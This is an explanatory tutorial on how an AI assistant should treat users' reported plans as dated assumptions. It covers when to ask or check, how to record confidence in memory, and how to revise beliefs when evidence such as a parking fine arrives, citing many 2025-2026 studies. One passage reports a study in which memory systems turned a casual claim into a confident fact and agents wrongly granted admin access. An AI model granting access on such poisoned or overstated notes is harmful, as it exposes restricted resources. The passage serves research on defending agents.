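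Experiments with simulated users support acting first when mistakes are easy to correct. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an agent that estimates how much an answer from the user would improve its next action, subtracts a penalty for asking, and compares the result with acting immediately. They tested it on ambiguous questions, in one setting where the agent's first answer was final and another where the user could correct it. In a comparison using a small Llama model, their agent asked fewer questions when the user could correct it, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The total rose for every other method in that comparison.

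A tool lookup is often so little trouble that the agent should do it even when it wouldn't ask the user. With C at 0.1, the threshold for the restaurant rises from 0.90 to 0.99, so an agent at 0.97 should check. But a flight-status page shows only whether the plane landed. If cancellation accounts for half of the remaining doubt, the check reduces the expected loss by half, or 0.15. That is only slightly more than C, so the check is barely worthwhile. The user's phone location would resolve more of the doubt, but the user may find that lookup intrusive, and the designer should include that in C.

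Asking the user doesn't help when they don't know the answer either. Someone who asks whether they have already taken a tablet has probably forgotten. The agent should tell them it only has a record of the plan to take it, and refer them to the medicine's leaflet or a pharmacist.

Horvitz also recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when uncertain. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week. Similarly, the agent can prepare the house-sitter's payment and leave it for the user to approve. The user answers the question by approving the payment, with almost no extra effort.

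### What too many questions cost

Suppose an agent is tracking 20 plans whose dates have passed, each with p = 0.97 and W = 10. Asking about all of them puts a burden of 20 on the user, while assuming they all happened has an expected harm of 6. The burden of asking is probably higher than 20, because people who get many needless questions stop reading them carefully and may then miss the one about the payment.

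One answer can serve several tasks. If five later tasks depend on whether the user is home, each with an expected loss of 0.3, asking once incurs a loss of 1 but avoids a total expected loss of 1.5. An agent that considers each task separately will never ask, because 0.3 is less than 1.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, measured the trade-off in two versions of a guessing game. The agent could earn 1 point for identifying an animal among 100, or 10 points for picking a patient's illness from 15. When agents asked a fixed number of questions, their score after deductions for asking first rose with the number and then fell. An agent that asked until its confidence reached a set level could do well, but the best level depended on the deduction per question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best level was 0.9 when each question lost the agent 0.01 points and 0.5 when it lost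 0.10. The formula predicts this shift, because the threshold falls as C rises.

Dong and colleagues' own agent calculates the value of each possible question and asks only if that value exceeds the penalty for asking. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, it kept asking about the illness for several rounds after the confidence-based agent had stopped, and scored 5.01 points against 3.65 for the best alternative. At higher penalties, it still asked too many questions. It scored 1.38 against 2.28 at 0.10, and at 0.20 it scored below zero, while an agent that never asked scored zero. Both studies had to choose a penalty for interrupting the user, and neither measured how much real people mind being asked.

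### TicToc: do models know when to check again?

A tool result gets old just as a user's report does. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025, first titled *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*) introduces TicToc, a test of whether models notice this. The first version, from October 2025, has 34 scenarios, and the later one has 76 scenarios and 1,864 conversations. In each conversation, the agent calls a tool, and the user later asks something that the earlier result might answer. For example, the agent books a flight and the user later asks whether the booking went through.

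The researchers wrote sample conversations by hand, had GPT-4o generate more, and filtered them with a second model and by reading them. They then gave each conversation three versions that differ only in the time before the last message. The gaps vary randomly around these averages:

| How fast the information changes | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | tax brackets | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
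| Moderately | hotel rooms | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast | stock orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

For the first version, six people judged whether the agent should call the tool again, and the researchers kept only cases on which at least five agreed. The majority favoured a new call in 1,147 of these cases and reusing the old result in 232. For the later version, students and paid online workers could also say they were unsure but leaned one way. The researchers rejected surveys from people who repeatedly wanted a new call after a short gap but not after a longer one.

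Cheng and colleagues then tested 18 models, using a score on which random guessing gets about 50%. The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them. Timestamps made most models call the tool more often whether the old result was out of date or fresh, although they should have called it less often when the result was fresh. Stating the elapsed time outright added at most 4 points. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, regardless of the timestamps, so they may have been using the number of messages to judge how old a result was.

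Reminding the models to be aware of the time had almost no effect. Example rules about when to call the tool helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Training on the human preferences worked much better. Five open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, improved greatly on scenarios they had not seen in training.

TicToc didn't specify how much a mistake would matter, so each rater had to guess. It also tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Newer evidence covers related skills. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents how long a task they had just finished had taken. Removing the time cues from the record multiplied the typical error by 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5 for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Having the date isn't always enough, since Su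 and colleagues found that agents reliably checked the clock but still often described past appointments as upcoming.

Code can do part of this step. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to choose actions that depend on elapsed time, such as whether to refresh stored data or collect a finished job. The trained model chose correctly 98.9% of the time when the prompt included timestamps, but they still recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks because it is more transparent and reliable. In the Lisbon case, code can subtract 17 June from 1 July and compare p with the threshold, while the model judges what the task depends on.

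### Can a model supply the probability?

The threshold works well only if p is accurate, and a model that always reports 0.99 for p will hardly ever ask. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Larger models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always saying 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question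 (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Ignorance alone can't explain that score, because always saying 25% requires no knowledge. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so 0.103 doesn't by itself show that the stated probabilities are accurate.

No model could know the answers to some of the questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models usually gave 25% for these, which suggests that they can recognise when they are guessing. A model also can't know whether a particular user flew home, but 25% would be a bad answer there, given the failure rates in Step 2.

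*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation for some of the bad estimates. Models have an internal signal that tracks their accuracy well, but the confidence they state is nearly unrelated to that signal. Adjusting the output to match the signal made the stated confidence more accurate. This adjustment requires access to a model's internals, which most people who build agents on commercial models don't have.

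More reasoning doesn't reliably make a model ask when it should. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at reasoning effort settings above low, and concluded that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer instead of considering whether to ask.

The objection therefore applies to an agent that asks a model "how sure are you?" and compares the reply with 0.99. It matters less when p comes from failure rates and a model of who would have reported what, as in Step 3. Step 3 also showed that a rough p is enough for the restaurant. For the payment, though, the agent would have to tell 0.985 from 0.995, and nobody can do that for one person's trip. A designer who doesn't trust any estimate above 0.95 can cap p at 0.95. The agent will then check whenever a mistake would be more than 20 times as bad as having to check, which covers the payment and the tablet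 whatever confidence the model reports.

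## Step 5: record an assumption so that it is not mistaken for an observation

By the end of the conversation on 1 July, the agent has suggested restaurants near the user's home and drafted the house-sitter's payment for the user to approve, both on the assumption that the user came back from Lisbon. If it then saves the note "The user returned from Lisbon on 17 June", a model that reads the note in August can't tell whether the information came from a flight-status page, from the user or only from the calendar.

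That model may also have a different task. In Step 4, a probability of 0.97 was high enough to suggest a restaurant but too low to send a payment. The note should therefore include the information a later reader needs to reassess the assumption.

### A record of the return from Lisbon

The record below does this with eight fields. The confidence figures are invented.

| Field | 10 June | 18 June | 1 July |
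|---|---|---|---|
| User's own words | "Just parked here, flying to Lisbon, back on the 17th." | unchanged | unchanged |
| Time said | 10 June | unchanged | unchanged |
| Time of the event | 17 June | unchanged | unchanged |
| Basis | told | inferred | inferred |
| Rests on | "the 17th" means 17 June | the user carried out the plan | the user carried out the plan |
| Status | upcoming | passed, outcome unknown | passed, outcome unknown |
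| Confidence | 0.90 that the user will be back by the 18th | 0.90 that the user is back | 0.97 that the user is back |
| Review date | 18 June | the user's next message | before the house-sitter's payment goes out |

The first three rows never change, because later events can't alter what the user said on 10 June. The other rows hold the agent's current view of the return. Each confidence figure comes with the claim it applies to, since being back by 18 June and being back by 1 July are different claims.

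Ordinary code can enforce the most important rules. When the date passes, the status changes from "upcoming" to "passed, outcome unknown". It changes to "confirmed" or "refuted" only when a report arrives from a tool or the user. A user's statement counts as a report only if it came after the event was due, so what the user said on 10 June doesn't count. Code can check this by comparing the two times in the record. The agent's own notes never count as reports. Otherwise the agent could write down a guess on 1 July, find it again on 8 July and take it as confirmation.

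People make a similar mistake when remembering their own actions. *Psychologist*, a University of Illinois news article (Ciciora, 2020), describes five experiments by Dolores Albarracín and colleagues. Participants chose job candidates and either hired them, formed an intention to hire them later, or made an unrelated judgment. After a delay, they were asked whether they had acted or only intended to act on each candidate. Some remembered hiring people they had only meant to hire, and guessing did not explain all of these errors. Keeping track of whether they had acted reduced the errors more than keeping track of the intention did. In the agent's record, the status field keeps track of whether an action was taken.

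The experiments are also a reason to record an event the user has confirmed as "told" rather than "observed". Albarracín's team found that people confuse intending with doing in routine, repeated behaviour, so a user who reports having taken this morning's tablet may be remembering the intention. The same mistake is unlikely with an unusual event, such as a week in Lisbon.

### Keeping the reasons for a belief

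The "rests on" field is a small version of Jon Doyle's 1979 *truth maintenance system*, which stored the reasons for each belief so that a program could withdraw the belief when its reasons failed. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains that in such systems a problem solver draws inferences, while the truth maintenance system records each one as a *justification* and marks every statement as *in* (believed) or *out* (not believed, but not necessarily false).

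The system expresses a default as a justification that requires some other statement to be out. In the Lisbon case, "the user returned" is in because the plan is in and "there was an obstacle" is out. "The user is home" is in because "the user returned" is in, and the draft payment depends on "the user is home". Suppose the agent then learns of a strike at Lisbon airport on 17 June. "There was an obstacle" goes in, so "the user returned" goes out, along with everything that depended on it. Neither "the user returned" nor "the user stayed in Lisbon" is then in, as recommended in Step 2 after a strike.

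Doyle's kind of system keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer needed to compare conflicting possibilities side by side, for example when working out which component of an electronic circuit was faulty. His assumption-based version labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. For the trip, three assumptions are enough:

- R: the user flew home from Lisbon.
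- D: after landing, the user drove the car home.
- X: the airline cancelled the outward flight, and the user drove straight home on 10 June.

Leaving aside the persistence default, which carries each conclusion forward to 1 July, the labels are:

| Statement | Holds under |
|---|---|
| The user parked at the airport on 10 June | no assumptions |
| The user is home | {R} or {X} |
| The car is home | {R, D} or {X} |
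| The user has been to Lisbon | {R} |

R and X can't both be true, so the system stores {R, X} as a *nogood*, a combination of assumptions that leads to a contradiction. This affects only statements that depend on both, and there are none here. If the agent learns that the airline cancelled the outward flight, it can tell from the labels that it must not ask "How was Lisbon?" but can keep the restaurant suggestion.

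An agent's memory needs a list of the assumptions behind each conclusion the agent has acted on. Without one, an agent that learns on 3 July that the user is still in Lisbon has to reread everything it has written since 17 June to find what depended on the assumed return. The memory rarely needs full labels, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly as assumptions are added.

### Beliefs that hold only if someone carries out a plan

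Yoav Shoham's article *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009) started a line of work in which an agent keeps separate databases of beliefs and intentions, and keeps the two consistent. *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions* (van Zee, Dastani and colleagues, 2015) sets out Shoham's conditions. An agent that intends an action must believe that the action's effects will follow. It doesn't have to believe that the preconditions hold, as long as it doesn't believe that they fail.

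Taken literally, the condition on effects leads to the "Little Nell" problem, which McDermott identified in 1982. A robot intends to rescue Nell from the path of a train, so it believes she will be safe, sees no further reason to rescue her, and drops the intention. Similarly, an agent that stores "the user returned" based on a plan loses its reason to check whether the user did.

The solution is to separate the beliefs that depend on intentions from those that don't. van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, use the term *strong beliefs* for those that hold whatever the agent does. The *weak beliefs* are what the agent gets by adding its intended actions:

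WB(SB, I) = Cn(SB ∪ {do(a)ₜ | (a, t) ∈ I})

SB is the set of strong beliefs, and I is the set of intentions, each consisting of an action a and a time t. The formula do(a)ₜ means that the agent does a at time t, and Cn adds everything that logically follows. In the paper's example, a household robot can afford either groceries or cleaning equipment, and it strongly believes that it can't buy both. Once it intends to buy food, it weakly believes that it will have food, and it can plan to cook in the afternoon. If it learns that it doesn't have enough money, it drops the intention and the beliefs that depended on it.

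This fits the file conversion and the house-sitter's payment, which the agent itself intends, but it is the user who intends the return from Lisbon. The 2015 paper also covers other agents' actions in a shared plan, and a designer could extend the idea to a user's private plans. But the formula has no term for whether anyone carried out the action, so the status field records that. Without it, a weak belief about 17 June would look the same on 10 June and on 1 July.

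*Why Knowledge Representation Matters* (Shoham, 2016) describes how the same gap became a feature of Timeful, a calendar app that grew out of this research. Users could tick off tasks, habits and projects but not events, because the designers reasoned that "a meeting is accomplished by being scheduled". The app's data format therefore had the occurrence default built in. This does no harm to someone planning a week, but an agent that read such a calendar as evidence of what happened would count every missed appointment as attended.

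Some LLM memory systems now separate evidence from inference. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sorts memories into facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, opinions with a confidence score from 0 to 1, and summaries that the system compiles from stored facts. The paper calls the summaries "observations", although nobody observed them directly. Each memory records the interval in which something happened and, separately, when it was mentioned. With an open 20-billion-parameter model, the system scored 83.6% on LongMemEval, a test of long-term conversational memory. The same model scored 39% when given the full conversations. The system also has an elaborate search method, so these scores don't show how much the separation contributed.

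This scheme has no clear place for an expected event. It would probably store "Back on the 17th" as a fact, but only opinions get a confidence score. As in the MemBuilder notes described earlier, no field shows whether the event happened.

### What models do to the wording

The record keeps the user's own words because models change them when they write notes. Models often stored "I am working at Corvida" as "The user works at Corvida" (Step 2), which loses a hint that the job may be temporary. Panthi and colleagues measured this with a benchmark called LAPSE. Each item is a pair of conversations that are identical except for the verb form in one statement. The pairs cover eight kinds of fact, including jobs, lodgings, vehicles and classes. A model reads one conversation and writes a note for future sessions.

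The 210 losses in 381 pairs came from DeepSeek V4 Flash (87 of 128), GPT-5.6 Luna (71 of 128) and GLM-5.2 (52 of 125). Across all 11 models in the study, there were 722 losses in 1,397 pairs, and again no pair in which only the plain present changed. The kinds of facts affected varied by model. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed all 16 statements about where someone was staying to the plain present, while GPT-5.6 Luna changed none of them. One model may therefore turn "I'm staying in Lisbon" into "stays in Lisbon" when another does not.

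Installable memory systems did the same. With DeepSeek V4 Flash writing the notes, mem0 flattened 49 of 128 statements, Graphiti 47 of the 95 it stored, and Letta 62 of 90. Mem0 also removed "at the moment" from 104 of 128 notes and "for now" from 91, usually leaving a date. With Gemini 3 Flash, mem0 flattened only 15 statements and removed "at the moment" once.

Asking the writing model to preserve tense and aspect is unreliable. It eliminated the problem for GPT-5.6 Luna, barely helped GLM-5.2, and made OLMo-2-32B worse, raising its share of flattened statements from 59% to 100%.

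### Whether later readers use the difference

Panthi and colleagues then gave models a dated note, a user request, and two tools, one to complete the request with the remembered value and one to ask the user to confirm the value first. The notes came in pairs that differed only in the verb. Because models differ in how readily they rely on old notes, the researchers chose the notes' age separately for each model.

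| Reader | Age of the note | Acted without asking, "works" | Acted without asking, "is working" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8 months | 64% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 month | 46% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 month | 53% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 months | 58% | 66% |

The gap for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could be due to chance, and the gap was reversed for Kimi K2.6. The verb made no difference for three other models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every note that was at least a month old, and Gemma 4 31B never asked. So preserving the verb gives a reader more evidence but doesn't ensure that the reader will be more careful. The study counted how often a model acted without asking, but didn't count how often the action turned out to be wrong.

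In an exploratory follow-up, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote down 120 facts in each of two verb forms, once as free text and once as a record with four fields: the user's words, a short version of the fact, the grammatical form, and the date. The free text lost the verb form in 99 of the 120 "is working" statements, while all 240 records kept the user's sentence.

GLM-5.2 then read both versions. With free text, it acted on the "works" note but not the "is working" note in 23 pairs, and did the reverse in 19, so the verb made almost no difference. With the records, the counts were 113 and 18. When the records lacked the field for the user's words, the counts were 49 and 25, so most of the effect came from that field.

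An empty field can mislead a reader. Graphiti has a field for the date on which a fact stops being true. When this field appeared as "valid until: not set", every model rated "is working" facts as more likely to still hold, and none treated the blank as unknown. The outcome in the Lisbon record is therefore written as "passed, outcome unknown" instead of being left blank.

### How casual remarks become facts

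Consolidation, the step in which a memory system turns conversation into stored facts, can also make a claim sound more certain. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) studied an agent that decides whether to give people access to restricted resources. One input mentioned, in the middle of a complaint about a coffee machine, that "Alice made admin last Friday". The memory system Mem0 stored the claim as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

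This can cause trouble even without an attacker. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice's promotion had been real but someone later revoked it. When the conversation mentioned the revocation, mem0 and another system, LangMem, updated their notes and the agent granted no requests wrongly. When the revocation happened outside the conversation, both systems kept the old claim as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's notes and 12 of 16 with LangMem's. Most of the original remarks were casual and quite definite, though Kwon describes them as hedged. The notes left out any sign that somebody had only mentioned the promotion in passing.

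In a separate test, Kwon put the false claim directly into the agent's input with different wording, and measured the share of requests that five models wrongly granted:

| Wording of the claim | Wrong grants, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a "system of record" | 81% |
| "Alice is reportedly an admin" | 68–81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0–40% |
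| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0–1% |

The models responded to how certain the sentence sounded and mostly ignored its source. A human reader takes "reportedly" to mean that the information is second-hand, but four of the five models granted as much access with the word as without it. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B left the word out when they explained their decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually noted that nobody had verified the claim and granted access anyway. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, and GPT-5.4, the strongest that Kwon tested, was mostly not misled by second-hand wording.

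Putting a label next to a confident sentence worked less well than stating the doubt in the sentence itself. With an "unverified" tag beside mem0's note, the models still wrongly granted 28% to 52% of requests, compared with 72% without the tag. A strong instruction not to trust the note made every model refer every request to a human, even when the note was correct. The models made good decisions again when they could check a second source, a staff directory. For the house-sitter's payment, the user's approval serves as the second source.

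Kwon also told the model that writes the notes to keep any hedge or attribution. Wrong grants on second-hand claims fell from 45% to 10%, and the notes still recorded confident statements as confident. This worked better than LAPSE's instruction to preserve tense, perhaps because a model can copy a word like "probably" but easily normalises verb forms.

### Numbers, words or categories

An agent can mark its confidence with a number such as 0.97, a word such as "probably", or a category such as "passed, outcome unknown".

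Code can compare a number with the threshold from Step 4, but 0.97 means little once it is separated from its claim and date. Neither Kwon nor Panthi and colleagues tested whether a numerical confidence survives rewriting, or whether readers act on it. Words need no explanation, so they suit a model that reads free text, but writers drop them and readers weigh them differently. A category is the easiest mark to check, because code can set it from the dates and reject any value that isn't on the list. CUPMEM, a research prototype that Step 6 covers, also uses status labels. But a category has the same weakness as Kwon's tag if a model sees it beside a confident sentence.

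The agent can use all three in different places. Code stores the number and the category, copies the user's words unchanged, and keeps all of these out of reach of any model that consolidates memories. When a later model needs the record, code builds the text from the fields, so that the doubt is part of the claim:

> As of 10 June, the user planned to return from Lisbon on 17 June. Nobody has reported whether they did. On 1 July the agent assumed they were back and drafted the house-sitter's payment.

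If the memory system stores only free text, this wording is still a good choice. It gives the dates and uses "planned" as its main verb, so the note contains no confident statement about the return that a model could keep when shortening it. A designer should test the wording on the system's own writing model, since the same cue survived with one model and disappeared with another.

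## Step 6: correct the record when evidence arrives

Later on 1 July, the user forwards an email from the airport car park with a fine for overstaying, dated 25 June, and asks whether to appeal. Until now, the agent has assumed that the user came back from Lisbon on 17 June and probably collected the car that day.

The email arrived on 1 July, but it shows where the car was on 25 June, so the agent has to correct its account of the past three weeks before it can work out what is true today. A system that always treats its newest note as current would instead store "the car is at the airport".

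### Belief revision and belief update

*Belief revision* means changing beliefs after learning more about a situation that has not itself changed. *Belief update* means changing them because the world has changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon, who clarified the distinction in 1991, used the example of a room in which either a book or a magazine is on the floor, but not both. Suppose someone then learns that the book is on the floor. What follows about the magazine depends on how they learned it:

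| Possible beforehand | After someone looks and reports that the book is on the floor | After a robot puts the book on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Only the book is on the floor | still possible | only the book is on the floor |
| Only the magazine is on the floor | ruled out | both are on the floor |

After the report, the agent should revise its beliefs and conclude that the magazine can't be on the floor. It should instead update them after the robot's action, which leaves open whether the magazine is there.

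The standard theory of revision, by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, requires the agent to accept the new information. If the information fits the old beliefs, the agent simply adds it. Otherwise the agent gives up as few old beliefs as it can. Update instead takes each situation the agent considers possible and changes it as little as the new information requires. Katsuno and Mendelzon express this in one of their conditions, where K₁ and K₂ are the possible situations, φ is the new information and ⋄ is the update operation:

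(K₁ ∨ K₂) ⋄ φ is equivalent to (K₁ ⋄ φ) ∨ (K₂ ⋄ φ)

Suppose the agent believes that the car has been at home since 17 June and then learns that it is at the airport. If the agent revises, it concludes that the car never left the airport. If it updates, it concludes that somebody drove the car back there. A fine for overstaying supports revision. A ticket for stopping outside the departures hall would have supported update, because the user might have driven back to drop off a friend.

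An agent that dates its beliefs can consider both explanations with a single operation. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, point out that revision works in a changing world as long as the truth of each sentence stays fixed. Adding a date fixes it. If "the car was at the airport on 25 June" is true, it stays true after the car leaves. When they replaced each sentence in a system that follows the rules of update with a series of dated ones, the result met nearly all their conditions for revision. The main exception was that revision requires the agent to be able to rank any two possible histories by plausibility, which update does not.

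Because the records from Step 5 are dated, the agent can treat the fine as new information about a fixed past. That past might also include a drive back to the airport.

### The stolen car problem

The agent still needs a way to choose between histories. Preferring late changes gave the right answer to the Yale shooting problem in Step 1, but it works badly when someone discovers a change afterwards. In Kautz's example, the owner of a parked car returns to find it gone. The thief could have come at any time since the owner left. A reasoner that lets every fact persist as long as possible concludes that the theft happened just before the owner returned.

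Suppose the Lisbon user landed on 1 July and found an empty parking space. The fine shows that the car was still there on 25 June. An agent that assumed changes happen as late as possible would help the user write an insurance claim for a theft on 1 July, although the car could have disappeared at any point in the previous six days.

Friedman and Halpern found the same preference in belief update. In their example, based on Kautz's, a woman parks her car with a full tank outside her house and goes indoors. When she comes out, the car is where she left it, but she then notices that the tank is no longer full. Her husband also has a key, so he may well have borrowed the car while she was inside. But update implies that the fuel vanished after she came out, for no known reason.

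This is because update, too, places unusual events as late as possible. If the husband borrowed the car, something unusual happened while she was indoors. If the fuel vanished, nothing unusual happened until she looked at the gauge, so update selects that history.

Update also starts only from current beliefs. When the woman finds the car where she left it, her beliefs don't change because she already expected it there. When she later sees the gauge, update treats her as if she had just parked the car and can't account for her time indoors. Friedman and Halpern conclude that update is safe only when each observation is detailed enough to identify what changed. They find this plausible for databases but less so for reasoning about actions.

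An agent that stores only the latest value of each fact has the same limitation. If it had replaced the 10 June note with "the car is at home", it would have no earlier report to compare with the fine.

### Histories with the fewest surprises

A better method is to consider all the dated observations together. In *Reasoning about unpredicted change and explicit time* (2024, but dating from the 1990s), Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang call a change in a fluent with no known cause a *surprise*. They look for the smallest sets of surprises that fit every observation. They later named this approach *belief extrapolation*, which is also the title of their 2011 article.

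The method has three steps:

1. For each fluent, list the times at which an observation mentions it.
2. Assume that the fluent kept its value between each of these times and the next.
3. If these assumptions contradict the observations, find the smallest sets of assumptions whose removal makes everything consistent. Each removed assumption is a surprise that took place somewhere in that interval.

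In the parking example, the car was in the same place on 10 June and 25 June, but the space was empty on 1 July. The agent can keep the assumption that the car didn't move between the first two dates, but it has to drop the assumption that the car stayed put from 25 June to 1 July. It can conclude only that the car left at some time in that second interval. The search in the third step resembles finding the faulty components in a circuit, so algorithms for that purpose, such as de Kleer's from Step 5, can do it.

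Often several explanations are equally small. In one of Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang's examples, somebody reports at 6:00 pm that a cat called Albert is asleep indoors, and at 6:15 that another cat, Bart, is too. At 6:20, a cat that could be either of them is in the garden. One surprise is enough, but it could be Albert's or Bart's. If ε is a cat's chance of going out in any given minute, the chance that it goes out at least once in n minutes is

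1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about n × ε when ε is very small.

Albert had 20 minutes to go out and Bart had 5. If the two are equally restless, the cat in the garden is Albert with probability 20 / (20 + 5), or 0.8. If Bart is four times as restless as Albert, the probabilities are equal. Here a later observation changes the agent's beliefs about earlier times, whereas Dean and Kanazawa's approach in Step 3 only calculates forward from the past to the present.

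Minimising surprises is a good guide only if changes are rare over the whole period. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang show that when changes are more common, explanations with extra changes can be quite probable. For example, suppose someone sees a commuter's car outside its owner's house on Monday night and again on Friday night. The explanation with no surprises is that the car never moved, but it has probably been to work and back four times.

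The method also applies only to changes the agent had no reason to expect. If the agent counted the user's return from Lisbon as a surprise, the best history would be one in which the user never came home. The agent should instead count a surprise when an expected event fails to happen. The fine then has two explanations with one surprise each. Either the user came back on time but didn't collect the car, or the return was delayed beyond 25 June.

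### What the fine shows

Counting surprises can't separate these two explanations, but the invented probabilities from the earlier steps can. The agent put the probability of a return by 18 June at 0.90 and by 1 July at 0.95. Suppose it puts a return by 25 June at 0.93. If the user returned, there was a 0.98 chance that they collected the car. Someone who had collected it would not get a fine for overstaying on 25 June, so the agent rules that history out and rescales the rest:

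| History | Before the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Back by 25 June and collected the car | 0.911 | 0 |
| Back by 25 June without the car | 0.019 | 0.21 |
| Back between 26 June and 1 July | 0.020 | 0.23 |
| Still away on 1 July | 0.050 | 0.56 |

The table leaves out the user's silence about the trip, which had raised the probability of a return from 0.95 to 0.97. Something went wrong in each remaining history, so silence is about equally likely in all of them.

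The agent should withdraw "the car left the airport on 17 June", since the fine refutes it. The best explanation of an uncollected car is that its owner was not there to collect it, so the agent should also lower its probability that the user got back on time from 0.90 to about 0.20, and its probability that they are home now from 0.97 to 0.44. This makes the restaurant suggestions doubtful.

An agent can learn from the form of evidence as well as from its content. Friedman and Halpern note that both revision and update assume that an observation conveys nothing except that its content is true. In their example, a trekker in Nepal who sees on television that it is raining in Boston may also have learned that Nepal has cable television. The user can forward an email from anywhere, but if they had sent a photo of a paper ticket on the windscreen, the agent could have inferred that they had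 been back to the car since 25 June and were probably home.

### When the first belief was wrong

Sometimes the agent's mistaken belief dates from before any of the events. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2014) illustrates this with a variant of a puzzle by Robert Moore. An agent has a beaker that contains either an acid or a base, and a piece of white paper that it believes to be litmus paper, which turns red in acid and blue in a base. The agent dips the paper, and it stays white.

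An agent that handles the two events in order first updates its beliefs for the dip and expects the paper to be red or blue. It then revises them when it sees that the paper is white. The usual rules of revision allow it to end up believing that it is holding white litmus paper, which is impossible after the dip. It should conclude that the paper was never litmus paper and that the beaker could contain either liquid.

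Hunter and Delgrande get this result by carrying the observation back to the start. Let κ be the agent's initial beliefs, A the action and α the observation. The symbol * stands for revision, and α⁻¹(A) is the set of starting situations from which A leads to α. The agent corrects its initial beliefs and then works forward again:

κ₀ = κ * α⁻¹(A)

κ₁ = κ₀ ⋄ A

Only ordinary paper stays white after a dip, so in the corrected initial beliefs κ₀, the paper is ordinary. Dipping ordinary paper changes nothing, so κ₁ is the same as κ₀.

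Correcting the record is useful for tasks that an agent starts itself. Suppose the log shows that a file conversion ran normally, but the converted file won't open. If the converter produces unreadable files only from damaged originals, the original was damaged before the agent began. Running the conversion again would be pointless, and so would any other task the agent had planned for that original.

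The method assumes that the agent knows which actions took place and that they all worked. That is reasonable for a logged conversion but not for the trip, where the user's actions are the main uncertainty. *Belief Change with Uncertain Action Histories* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2015) handles such cases by having the agent give a plausibility value to each action as well as to each state.

For the trip, the agent should check whether "the 17th" in the original message meant 17 June. It knows to check this because the "rests on" field in the Step 5 record lists that reading. If the user is still away on 1 July, perhaps they meant 17 July. But someone planning a five-week trip would probably have paid for five weeks' parking, so the fine counts against this, and the agent can keep its reading of the date.

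### Asking, then correcting the record

With a probability of 0.44, the agent is well below the 0.90 it needed to suggest restaurants near the user's home. It also can't give advice on the appeal without knowing why the car was late. One question covers both, so it asks whether the user is back and what delayed the car. The user replies that they fell ill in Lisbon, flew home on 28 June and drove the car home that night. The agent's records change twice:

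| Record | Before the fine | After the fine | After the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user parked at the airport on 10 June | told | told | told |
| The user returned on 17 June | passed, outcome unknown | passed, outcome unknown | refuted; returned on 28 June |
| The user collected the car on 17 June | passed, outcome unknown | refuted | refuted; collected on 28 June |
| The user is home on 1 July | assumed, 0.97 | no longer assumed, 0.44 | confirmed |
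| House-sitter's payment | drafted | on hold | check the amount |

The restaurant suggestions turn out to be fine, although the agent had assumed the wrong return date. The drafted payment may be too low, because the house-sitter probably stayed 11 days longer than planned.

Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe a general form of this reasoning, which combines revision with update. Someone goes to bed believing that the lawn is dry and wakes to find it wet. They revise that belief, infer that it rained, and conclude that the road must be wet too. After the agent has found an event that explains the evidence, it should likewise work out what else the event changed.

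### STALE: do models notice that a belief is out of date?

Theories of belief change assume that the agent can tell when new information conflicts with an old belief. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this, using 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without openly contradicting it. In half of the test, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as when a user who cycles to work later breaks a leg.

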